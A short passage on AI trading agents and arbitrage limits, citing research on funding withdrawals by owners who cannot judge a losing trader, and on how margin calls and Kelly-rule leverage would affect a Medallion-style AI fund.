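In *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar use a model of how traders raise funds to predict that money clients can't withdraw helps a trader recover from losses. But an owner can also withdraw money. Shleifer and Vishny note that a boss unsure of a subordinate's ability may close a losing position before anyone knows whether it was a mistake. If an AI had just lost half its money, its owner would have to decide whether the opportunity had improved or the model had stopped working, which would be especially hard if the AI understood the market much better than the owner did.

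An AI could avoid margin calls by never borrowing or selling short. In Brown's example, this would reduce the typical annual gain only from 38% to 32%. But a trader like Medallion, which used heavy borrowing to magnify a small edge, would lose nearly all its gains. If Medallion's investments earn about 5% a year, the Kelly rule permits leverage of 12.5 as long as their volatility is below about 6.5%, which is plausible for a fund that makes thousands of small, brief bets. An AI that made its money the same way would depend heavily on its lenders.
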